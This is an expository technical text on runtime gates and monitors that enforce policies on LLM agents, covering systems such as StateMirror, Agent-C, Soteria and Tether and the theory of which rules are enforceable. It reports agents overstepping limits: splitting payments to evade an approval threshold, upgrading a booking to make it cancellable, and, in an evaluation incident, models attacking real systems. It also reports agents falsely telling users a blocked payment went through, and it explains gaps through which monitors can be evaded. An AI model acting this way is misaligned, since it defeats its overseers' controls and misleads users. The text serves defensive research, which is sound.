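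In the robot test, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without rules and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with rules. With rules taken from earlier work, the vehicle in the driving test obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios. The researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of each risk, so the coding result shows how well rules stop hazards that somebody has already described.

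Evaluating the predicates took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent. Writing good rules is harder. When a language model wrote the driving rules, they prevented violations in only five of the eight scenarios. One of its rules made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted the distances at which the car follows, yields and overtakes.

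### Conditions hidden in the call

A gate can also derive some conditions from the call itself. For example, a coding agent's call to run the script reproduce.py needs that file to exist in the current folder, while a call to create a file needs only the parent folder to exist.

StateMirror, the checker by Shan and colleagues, turns such assumptions into predicates without a language model. It analyses the command or the program code, extracts each assumption as a typed predicate such as "file exists" or "module can be imported", and tests it by reading the workspace without changing anything. If *φ*(*a*) is the set of predicates that action *a* assumes and *ψ*(*p*, *s*) tests predicate *p* in state *s*, the false assumptions are

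*H*(*a*, *s*) = { *p* ∈ *φ*(*a*) : *ψ*(*p*, *s*) = false }.

StateMirror flags the call when this set contains anything.

In a test on 2,508 calls from failed runs, StateMirror caught 1,011 of the 1,401 calls with a false assumption (72%) and wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 others. When Shan and colleagues skipped the look-up and flagged every call with an extracted assumption, false alarms rose from 64 to 995, which shows how much the checker depends on facts from outside the call. Nearly three quarters of the misses occurred because StateMirror failed to extract the assumption from the code or reconstruct the relevant file. The best of three language-model judges caught 749 of the bad calls and raised 330 false alarms. It took a median of almost 18 seconds per call, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror.

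Althoubi applied the same idea to 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer, covering 482 programs. One fifth of the commands were valid. The rest were divided equally among four faults: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option, and an invalid short option. The full checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

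The checks for syntax and for missing programs use the computer's own command interpreter and program search, and so they caught every command with those faults and blocked no valid ones. These commands were half of the invalid ones in the benchmark, so the share caught reflects the benchmark's design. All 198 false alarms came from the check on options, which compares each option with the program's help text, and help texts are often incomplete. Althoubi suggests letting the syntax and missing-program checks block a command, while a suspicious option produces only a warning.

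The gate may work less well in real use. Its search for missing programs overlooks user-defined shortcuts, so it could reject some valid commands. Althoubi also created the faults artificially on one computer, and the only real model output in the study was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid. The study assumes that the agent makes mistakes but is not hostile. A correctly written command to delete the wrong folder passes every check, so the gate would not stop an agent that deleted the folder on purpose.

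### What the agent is told after a block

A blocked agent usually carries on, so the gate's message affects what it does next. StateMirror's message identifies the false assumption, for example that a module exists but doesn't contain the requested name. In a controlled test, agents that received such a message replaced 95 of 100 faulty calls with calls that cleared the problem. In live runs, the first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases.

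To test whether blocking helped with whole tasks, Shan and colleagues replayed 79 runs up to the point where StateMirror had found a fault, then continued each with blocking switched on. Average running time fell by 15.8% and the amount of text processed by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without blocking. Almost all of these blocked calls would have failed anyway, so the gate mostly saved the time the agent would have spent discovering the failures.

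A payment over the cap is different because it would have succeeded without the gate, and the right response is often to stop. The message should state that no money has moved, which condition failed and who, if anyone, can change that. Otherwise the agent may tell the user that it has paid, as some models did in tests by Cartagena and Teixeira. The firm can guard against this by sending the user confirmations from the gate's record instead of relying on what the agent reports.

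Detailed messages also help an agent that is trying to get around the gate. An agent that learns that single payments over €1,000 need a manager's approval can split a €1,200 payment into three of €400. Vague messages would make honest mistakes harder to correct, and the agent could still find the limit by trial and error. It is better to set a condition that splitting can't get around, such as a cap on the daily total, and to hand the task to a person after several blocked attempts.

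### What a scope check would have needed

Sometimes the predicate is simple but nobody has supplied the fact it depends on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes such a case. The evaluations asked Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the environment. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look.

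Before each connection, a scope check would have tested whether the target was part of the exercise. Comparing names wouldn't have been enough, because in one of the incidents the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the check would have let the model through. The check couldn't have relied on the model's judgement either, because one model noticed signs that it was on the real internet and then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated.

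The check would have needed a list of the network addresses of the exercise's machines, supplied by the people who set them up, and would have had to block every other address, including public services where a model could upload files. The network is the natural place for this check, because one command can start a program that contacts thousands of machines, and a gate that inspects only the command might not detect their addresses. The check would have worked even though nobody knew about the open connection.

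"No internet access" was a precondition of the evaluations, and both firms assumed it was met. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But a model would still have had to follow that instruction, and in four of the six runs the model identified its target as real and continued the attack.

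## How can a check depend on earlier steps or on a whole plan?

A gate can check whether a network connection is in scope using only the connection's address and a list. Many other conditions depend on what has already happened in the run. A bank's assistant may change a customer's address only after it verifies the customer's identity. A shopping assistant may buy something only after the user confirms the purchase, and the small firm's assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access. A gate that enforces such a rule may have to allow a call the first time and block the same call the second time.

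### Rules about order

Temporal logic is a notation for conditions on sequences of events. The rules here need only four of its operators:

- G *p* ("always"): *p* holds at every step.
- F *p* ("eventually"): *p* holds now or at some later step.
- O *p* ("once"): *p* holds now or held at some earlier step.
- *p* S *q* ("since"): *q* held at some step, and *p* has held at every step after that.

Let *send* be true at any step where the assistant sends an email or a payment, and *revoke* at any step where the user revokes its access. The revocation rule is then

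G (*send* → ¬O *revoke*).

In words, the assistant may send something only if the user has not revoked its access at any earlier point. G (*revoke* → G ¬*send*) means the same, but the first version suits a gate better because it refers only to the past, which the gate has on record. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) list this rule among the properties that temporal logic can express, along with the rule that an agent must authenticate a customer before retrieving their order.

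The gate doesn't have to search the whole record at every call. It can run an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state when certain events occur. The revocation rule needs two states:

| State | Event | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | *send* | Allow | Active |
| Active | *revoke* | Record | Revoked |
| Revoked | *send* | Block | Revoked |
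| Either | Anything else | Allow | Unchanged |

A run of five steps shows how it works:

| Step | Event | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant emails Keller Printing | Active | Allow | Active |
| 2 | The assistant reads an invoice | Active | Allow | Active |
| 3 | The user presses "revoke" | Active | Record | Revoked |
| 4 | The assistant reads the inbox | Revoked | Allow | Revoked |
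| 5 | The assistant proposes paying Keller €500 | Revoked | Block | Revoked |

The gate would have allowed the same payment at step 2. It allows step 4 because the rule restricts only sending. If a firm wants revocation to stop the assistant from reading too, the rule has to say so.

If the user can restore access, the rule becomes G (*send* → (¬*revoke* S *grant*)), which allows a send only if the user has granted access and has not revoked it since. The automaton then starts in Revoked and moves to Active whenever the user grants access.

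The other two rules need slightly more memory. Verifying one customer's identity doesn't permit changes to another customer's account, so the gate has to keep a set of verified customers, equivalent to one small automaton per customer. Each purchase needs its own confirmation, so the automaton should leave its "confirmed" state after a purchase. Otherwise, a single "yes" from the user would cover any number of later purchases.

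All these rules apply to recorded events, so whether a run satisfies them also depends on how the software records those events. Barke and Murali describe an agent that acquires a resource and then delegates the work to a second agent, under a rule that nobody may acquire the resource again before its release. One log might record the release before the second agent starts, and another after it finishes. If the second agent also acquires the resource, the same run satisfies the rule in the first log and breaks it in the second.

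### Checking while the model writes its call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of tool calls while the model is still producing a call. Developers write the rules with predicates such as "Before" and "After". In a simulated online shop, for example, one rule lets the agent fetch an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C gets the facts about the order from the shop's own data, through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

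The model generates a tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines whether logical constraints can all be true together, checks the formula. If the constraints can't all be true, Agent-C discards the call before the tool runs, returns to where the model chose the tool, and has it choose again with a penalty for repeating the violation.

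This kind of backtracking requires the model's probabilities for every possible next piece of text. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all of these, so with these models Agent-C rejects the finished call and prompts the model again. In both versions, a call reaches the tools only if the solver has accepted it. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C gives it an error message at the next step, so the design guarantees compliance but doesn't guarantee that the model will complete its task. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C also checks whether the run is allowed to end. It can therefore detect a file that the agent opened and never closed, which checking each call individually would miss.

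The guarantee covers the formal rules, which may differ from the policy they are meant to express. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The condition in Kamath and colleagues' paper accepts any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card", without checking whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to a stranger's gift card would meet this condition, so the solver would approve it, and the refund could go through unless the refund tool makes these checks itself.

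Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline customer service. They counted a task towards utility only if the agent completed it and followed the policy.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

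The design should produce 100% conformance whenever the formal rules match the policy, so the change in utility is more informative. It shows that these models could usually find a permitted way to continue after a rejection. The effect was larger for Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, whose utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, compared with 37.4% under AgentSpec's rules.

### Verifying a plan before the first step

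Agent-C checks a call only when the model proposes it. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model instead writes a plan before it uses any tool, and a program then tries to prove that the plan follows the rules.

A plan is a diagram of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take that transition. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. Under a simplified policy, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and has not flown any of the flights. The model's first plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age, and cancels if the age is at most 24 hours, but it doesn't check whether the customer has flown.

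The verifier, a proof tool called Dafny, tests three things. The first is whether every call will satisfy its tool's precondition, given what earlier calls guarantee about their results. Dafny also tests whether the plan can get stuck. If one branch covered bookings less than 24 hours old and the other covered bookings more than 24 hours old, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have nowhere to go. Finally, Dafny tests the policy on every path through the plan. The rule on flown flights is

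∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*d* : No-Flown. *d* ≺ *c* ∧ *d*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *d*.result = true,

which means that every cancellation *c* must come after a check *d* on the same reservation that found no flown flights. The first plan contains a cancellation and no such check, so the proof fails. Soteria tells the model which rule the plan broke, and the model tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. A plan that made the check but ignored the answer would fail too, because the formula requires the result to be true.

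In Soteria's strict mode, the agent can then use only the tools that the verified plan permits in its current state. He and colleagues trace the corrected plan through eleven steps. Each successful tool call takes two steps, one to match it to the plan and one to execute it.

| Steps | State | What the model proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Look up | Fetch RES123 | Soteria stores the reservation |
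| 3 | Check flown | Cancel RES123 | Soteria blocks the call and lists the available actions |
| 4–5 | Check flown | Check for flown flights | None flown |
| 6–7 | Check age | Calculate the booking's age | 12 hours |
| 8 | Check rules | Nothing | 12 ≤ 24, so the plan moves on to cancelling |
| 9–10 | Cancel | Cancel RES123 | The airline cancels the reservation |
| 11 | Done | Any further call | Soteria drops it |

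Soteria blocks the cancellation at step 3 and allows the identical call at step 9, because the plan has reached a different state. The guarantee assumes that the tools behave as described and that the formal rules are correct. Strict mode also blocks harmless calls that aren't in the plan. For example, if the customer asks to see a second reservation just before the cancellation, the agent can't look it up.

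Soteria's measured results come from a looser mode that shows the model the plan's remaining steps but lets it choose any tool. A separate monitor checks each call against the rules and the trace so far. Across 207 tasks and four models, no run broke a formal rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best competing method. For the retail tasks, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%.

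He et al. also added the system's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks, which shows what each contributes. In this system, sub-plans are verified procedures the model can reuse, such as a standard cancellation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, success | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
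| Verification added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The violations disappeared only when the monitor checked each step. Verifying the plan alone made little difference, since the model could still depart from it. Planning seems instead to help the model act when a change is needed. Without a plan, Opus made the required change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a human. With Soteria, it always made a change when one was due.

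These figures warrant some caution. He and colleagues corrected and added formal rules while auditing the results, so the rules were already fitted to these tasks. When they repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per airline task as an agent with no guardrail, because it writes a new plan every time the customer says something.

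A check on the whole sequence can still miss a workaround that nobody wrote a rule against. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guardrail, upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He et al. say the policy doesn't permit this. But their formal rule on eligibility accepts any earlier lookup that shows a business-class booking, so the agent could satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade.

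### Keeping state about files

Airline tools have names and arguments that describe what they do, but a typed command may not show everything its program will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system. It records the program's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. From these it infers a list of simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy permits every action, and otherwise discards them.

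Between commands, Tether stores the agent's privileges, the sensitivity of each file, and a label for the highest sensitivity of anything the agent has read. In the paper's main example, a company's inventory is sensitive, a status report is public, and the agent may upload only public files to an outside site.

| Step | Command | Report's label before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow |
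| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and label the report Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Block |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical. Tether's rule, in simplified form, is

```
on uploadNet(src, dest)
if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
then allow else deny
```

where σ looks up a file's label and ⊑ means "is no more sensitive than". If the agent copies the inventory through ten temporary files first, the label follows each copy and the same rule blocks the upload.

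Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, evaluates each request separately. A shortened Cedar rule for the same purpose is

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Upload", resource)
when { resource.path == "scratch/report.txt" };
```

This rule allows both uploads, because the path is the same and nothing in the request shows that the contents have changed. A developer could store a label for each file elsewhere and pass it to Cedar with every request, but the developer's own software would then have to update the labels correctly. Cedar does have a safer default than the policy Sistla and colleagues tested. It denies any request that no rule permits, while that policy allows any action that no rule covers.

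Amazon's Dogwood adds temporal conditions to Cedar, including "since" and a version of "once" called "formerly". A Dogwood rule can forbid uploading a file if the agent copied the inventory into it within the last 24 hours and has not overwritten the file since. But Sistla and colleagues point out that this rule misses a copy made through a temporary file. Catching that copy requires a second, longer rule. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* copies, the developer needs *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns, so three kinds of copying and chains of up to three copies require 39. A broader rule could block every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless uploads. A label that moves with the data is a much simpler way to check this kind of condition than a search through past events.

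Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their test policy for runs of any length. One is that secret data never reaches the agent's context if none is there at the start. The proofs cover the simple actions that Tether infers from commands, so if Tether misses a way of copying a file, the label will be wrong and the proof won't help. The researchers looked for such gaps by generating many copying procedures at random and comparing the inferred actions with the correct ones.

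When recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents were replayed, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). On the same runs, the language-model judge in Anthropic's Claude Code caught 91.6% of the harmful ones and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the judge also received Tether's policy, it interrupted fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer harmful ones (89.2%).

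The perfect detection rate covers only runs whose actions Tether could trace and model, which leaves out background programs and databases. Sistla and colleagues also estimate that judging 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other requires understanding content, as when an agent adds malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit. They refined the policy using benchmark runs, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks. Because the runs were recordings, the test can't show whether an agent would have finished its work after an action was blocked.

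Tether's record of what the agent has read also causes some of the false alarms. In 17 of the 74 cases, the agent had run a command, such as a search through every file on the computer, that opened secret files along the way. Tether can't tell whether the agent used their contents, so it assumes the agent did and blocks later actions.

### Predicting a violation

Agent-C, Soteria and Tether block an action when it would break a rule. ProbGuard, from a team that includes AgentSpec's developers, tries to warn earlier. He and colleagues describe it as a monitor that predicts violations with a learned Markov chain. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another, which software can estimate by counting moves in past runs. If *P*(*s*, *s′*) is the probability of moving from state *s* to *s′*, then the probability *u*(*s*) of eventually reaching a violation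 from *s* is

*u*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s′*) · *u*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over all next states, and *u* is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe ending.

Suppose a household robot that heats soup turned the stove off before leaving the kitchen in 80% of past runs and left it on in the other 20%. In half of the runs where it left the stove on, it never came back to turn it off. The risk that the stove stays on is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% when the robot turns it on, and rises to 50% if the robot leaves without turning it off. A monitor with a 30% threshold would warn the robot as it leaves, when it can still go back. A monitor with a 5% threshold would interrupt every attempt to heat soup.

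A prediction like this relies on data from past runs, so its probabilities may no longer apply if the developer replaces the model or the robot moves to a different kitchen. A Markov chain also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the states don't record whether the robot set a timer, the chain will assign the same risk whether or not it did.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37% in one study of household agents. About a third of the unsafe actions remained, so a prediction can't replace a rule that blocks the action itself. Prediction is more useful for harms that build up over several steps, each of which is permitted.

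### A whole plan or one step at a time

Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the field's most important open problems. A gate that checks one step at a time can use everything in the trace, but it has no information about what the agent will need to do next. Suppose the firm's assistant orders brochures from Keller, which requires a €600 deposit and then €500 on the same day. The gate allows the deposit but blocks the second payment because of the daily cap, so the firm has paid a deposit on an order it can't complete that day. If both payments had been in a plan, a verifier could have added them up and rejected the plan before any money moved.

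That works only if the assistant knows both amounts in advance. If Keller names the second amount after receiving the deposit, the plan can only contain a branch, such as "pay if the total stays within the cap, otherwise ask the user". A verifier can prove that this branch obeys the cap, but not that the assistant can finish the order. The more an agent has to find out as it works, the less it can plan in advance, which is why Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation.

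Verifying a plan in advance also lengthens the time between checking an action and taking it. If the user revokes the assistant's access after the first of two planned payments, the second payment still matches the plan. Soteria's strict mode, which checks actions only against the plan, would allow the second payment unless the plan included a step to recheck the user's permission. A gate running the two-state automaton would block that payment.

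## Which conditions can a machine enforce in principle?

A gate with a two-state automaton can enforce the revocation rule on runs of any length. But no gate, however much memory it has, can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without also stopping some runs that obey the rule. The form of the rule causes this limit, which would remain even if the gate always had correct facts. To separate this limit from the problem of factual errors, we assume for now that every predicate returns the correct answer, although some need a fallible judge.

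### Rules that a finite trace can break

A policy divides all possible runs, including runs that never end, into those that comply and those that don't. A bad prefix is a finite trace that violates the policy however it continues. Under the daily cap, any trace in which Keller Printing has received €1,100 today is a bad prefix, because the day's total never falls.

A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. If *P* is the set of compliant runs and *x*[1..*n*] is the first *n* steps of a run *x*, this means

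*x* ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*n* ∀*y* : *x*[1..*n*] *y* ∉ *P*,

where *y* is any continuation. The term describes only the form of a rule, so "pay nobody except strangers" is a safety property too.

The confirmation rule, G (*pay* → F *confirm*), has no bad prefixes. If the assistant paid Keller on Monday and has no confirmation by Friday, one could still arrive on Saturday. Only a run that continues forever without a confirmation breaks the rule, and nobody can observe all of such a run. A rule is called a liveness property if every finite trace can be extended to satisfy it.

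### Monitors that can only watch and stop

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a system's steps one at a time and can only stop the system before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later or would have done in other runs, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. The monitor must also stop the system as soon as the run so far is unacceptable, because the run might end before a later step makes it acceptable. It must reject any violating run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that policies meeting these three requirements are safety properties, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

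One of Schneider's examples is a service provider whose customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't guarantee the service, because the provider can stop working.

The firm can avoid the problem by replacing the rule with a safety property. It can require a confirmation before the payment, G (*pay* → O *confirm*), though this no longer guarantees one afterwards. If the confirmation is Keller's receipt for the money, it can't come before the payment, but the firm could forbid any new payment until Keller has confirmed the last one. This rule is enforceable but weaker than the original, since one payment may never be confirmed.

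### Holding an action back

Many real monitors can do more than stop a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker modelled them as edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can enforce the confirmation rule. When the program tries to make a payment, the automaton reports success but sends nothing to the bank. If the confirmation arrives, the automaton releases the payment and the confirmation in their original order. If not, the payment never takes effect.

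This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run complies with such a property exactly when it has infinitely many compliant prefixes, so on a compliant run the monitor always reaches another point where it can release the actions it is holding. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

The method fails when obligations overlap. The paper's example is a system that must eventually close every resource it opens, and the same problem arises if each payment needs its own confirmation. Suppose the assistant always makes a new payment before the previous confirmation arrives. At least one payment is then always unconfirmed, so the monitor never finds a compliant prefix to release and holds everything forever, even though every confirmation eventually comes. Releasing each payment with its own confirmation would help,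 but it would change the order of events, and the basic theorem requires the monitor to output a compliant run exactly as the program produced it.

A monitor that holds back an action must also make it appear to the program that the action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't do this with an email if the program needs the reply, because the recipient can't reply until the email is sent. Whether a payment can wait depends on what counts as confirmation. If it is the manager's approval, the firm can hold the payment until the manager approves, and the rule becomes an ordinary precondition. If it is Keller's receipt, the firm can't wait for confirmation, because Keller issues the receipt only after being paid.

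### Ray's theorem on gates for agents

In Ray's model, the gate must decide about each action when the agent proposes it, and an action that takes effect is final. A firm that queues its payments for a daily run can wait to decide, but only until it sends the queue to the bank.

Ray's gate has to be sound and transparent. It is sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it neither blocks nor changes anything in a run whose proposals all comply.

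The theorem assumes a fixed list of predicates that always return the correct answer, and a policy that at least one run can satisfy. A deterministic gate can then enforce the policy soundly and transparently if and only if:

- the policy is a safety property, and
- an automaton of the type the gate uses can recognise exactly the good traces, meaning those that contain no bad prefix.

This type of automaton has a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers for values such as a customer's name, and counters, including a separate one for each payee if necessary. The condition on recognition rules out policies that need more memory or calculation than the automaton provides. If the gate can run any program, the condition is instead that a single program must be able to determine whether any given trace is good.

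One direction of the proof is by construction. If both conditions hold, the gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly the actions that would turn a good trace into a bad one. A blocked action has no outside effect, so the trace stays good. A compliant run never contains such an action, so the gate never interferes with it.

For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that isn't a safety property. Then some violating run *x* has no bad prefix. For the confirmation rule, *x* could be one payment followed by endless other work. The trace up to and including any step of *x* isn't bad, so some compliant run begins with the same trace. Transparency requires the gate to allow the step in that run. The gate has the same information in both runs, so it must also allow the step in *x*. It therefore allows every step of *x* and isn't sound, which contradicts the assumption.

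The policy must therefore be a safety property, and the gate itself provides the automaton. The gate allows every action in a good trace, because some compliant run begins that way, and refuses at least one action in a bad trace, because it is sound.

Ray shows that a gate can't escape this limit by deciding at random or by substituting other actions, though a good substitute may disrupt the user less than blocking the action would. The result depends on transparency, without which a gate could satisfy the confirmation rule by blocking every payment. The practical question for a firm with an unenforceable rule is therefore how much legitimate work a stricter, enforceable rule would stop.

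### Can a policy ever block anything?

Before enabling a policy, a developer might want to check that it can block something. Ray calls a policy nontrivial if it has at least one bad prefix. A rule that blocks transfers "above €1,000 and below €100" is trivial because no amount meets both conditions, so it probably contains a typing error. A tool that found all such mistakes would be useful in any policy language.

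Ray proves that no such tool can exist if policies may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can carry out any computation. One can store a whole memory as a single number, such as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ for the values *a*, *b* and *c*, while the other is used to multiply and divide that number.

The proof turns any two-counter program into a policy. Each step of the run executes one instruction, and reaching the program's "halt" instruction counts as a violation. The policy can therefore block something exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. A gate could still enforce the policy, since it only has to execute one instruction at each step. But a developer may be unable to tell in advance whether the policy will ever block anything.

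Caps and revocation avoid the problem because their counters never go down. If a cap is €1,000 and amounts are in whole euros, all totals above €1,000 have the same consequence, so an analysis tool can treat them as one value. That leaves 1,002 values (0 to 1,000, and "over"). The tool doesn't have to consider every payee either, because the totals are independent. If any payee's total can exceed the cap, it can do so in a run with only that payee. Each day gets a new counter, so no counter needs to be reset. Revocation adds only one mark, which the gate never removes. For policies of this form, Ray shows that a tool can always determine whether they are nontrivial, using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the policy.

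This guarantee requires each test to compare a counter with a fixed number, not with another counter. The rule "Refunds to a customer must not exceed that customer's payments" breaks this restriction because it compares two totals. Both totals only rise, but their difference can fall, so it can act as a counter that goes down. The analysis may still be possible with one such rule, but Ray's proof no longer covers it. A developer who wants to keep the guarantee could instead set a fixed limit on refunds per customer.

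### Events that a gate can't prevent

Schneider noted that there are even some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. One example is the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This rule has bad prefixes, but halting the system can't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the system.

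Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this distinction into the theory by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can refuse a login that comes too early, so the rule is enforceable.
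- The system must deliver within three time units of a request, unless it stops first. If three units have passed without a delivery, the rule still holds, but the next tick of the clock breaks it and the monitor can't prevent that tick. The rule is unenforceable.

Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold. Every violating run must contain an event that the monitor can prevent and after which the run can no longer comply. A program must be able to determine from the events so far whether a run can still comply. And a system that has done nothing yet must comply. For rules written as finite automata, software can check these conditions in advance and, if they hold, build the monitor.

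A monitor may also be able to cause some events itself. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore distinguishes four kinds of event. The clock tick in the table is Basin and colleagues' example.

| Kind of event | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
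| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before handling a request |
| Observable | No | No | A clock tick |

Whether a machine can enforce a condition depends partly on how a developer builds the system. A gate usually can't write a useful email for the agent, but a gate with its own mail account can send a standard acknowledgement. If the firm promises customers some reply within 24 hours, the gate can send the acknowledgement after 23 hours, so the firm keeps its promise even if the agent does nothing.

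Otherwise, the firm can move the condition to an action that the gate controls. Suppose the firm's account must never fall below €500, but the landlord collects the rent by direct debit. The gate can't stop the debit, but it can block any earlier payment that would leave less than €500 plus the rent. This works if the firm knows the amount of the rent in advance and starts with enough money.

### Rules that compare several runs

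Suppose the assistant is negotiating with Keller and knows that the firm would pay up to €800. The firm wants its emails to reveal nothing about this limit. If the assistant offers €450, the trace alone doesn't show whether it has kept the secret, because that depends on what it would have offered in runs with other limits. It has kept the secret if it would also have offered €450 with a limit of €500, but not if it always offers a bit more than half of the limit.

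Schneider used this kind of rule, called an information-flow policy, as an example of a policy that no watch-and-stop monitor can enforce exactly. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named conditions on whole sets of runs "hyperproperties". A safety property applies to each run separately, so preventing some runs can never break it, but under an information-flow policy, preventing runs can cause a leak. If a gate blocked only offers above the secret limit, Keller could learn the limit by observing which prices the assistant never offered.

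Running the program twice with different secrets doesn't fully solve the problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a program that must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. If a line differs, the program has leaked, but if the reports agree so far, the next line might still differ. And if one report stops while the other continues, an observer can't tell whether the run that stopped has finished or is just slow. So no method can always confirm compliance, and none can always confirm a violation.

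The usual solution is a stricter rule that applies to each run separately. Schneider's example is "no send after a file read", which a two-state automaton can enforce. A program that can't send anything after it reads a secret can't leak it in a message, but the rule also blocks every harmless message after the read. Tether is more precise because it labels files and blocks only uploads of data that might be sensitive, though some of those uploads may be harmless too. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes an earlier defence for agents, CaMeL, which separates the agent's trusted control flow from untrusted data and uses capabilities, or specific permissions, to restrict where information may go.

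All these rules depend on the developer identifying every way to send information. If "send" covers email but not calendar invitations, the assistant can reveal the limit in an invitation. The firm can avoid much of this work by changing the environment so that the assistant never receives the €800 limit and so can't reveal it. The assistant then has to ask someone else whether a price is acceptable, and the answers must not reveal the limit.

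### Programs that the agent writes

Agents often write a program and ask to run it. Rice's theorem limits what a gate can determine from the program's code before approving it. For any nontrivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "this agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of such a property. The theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, including most ordinary programming languages.

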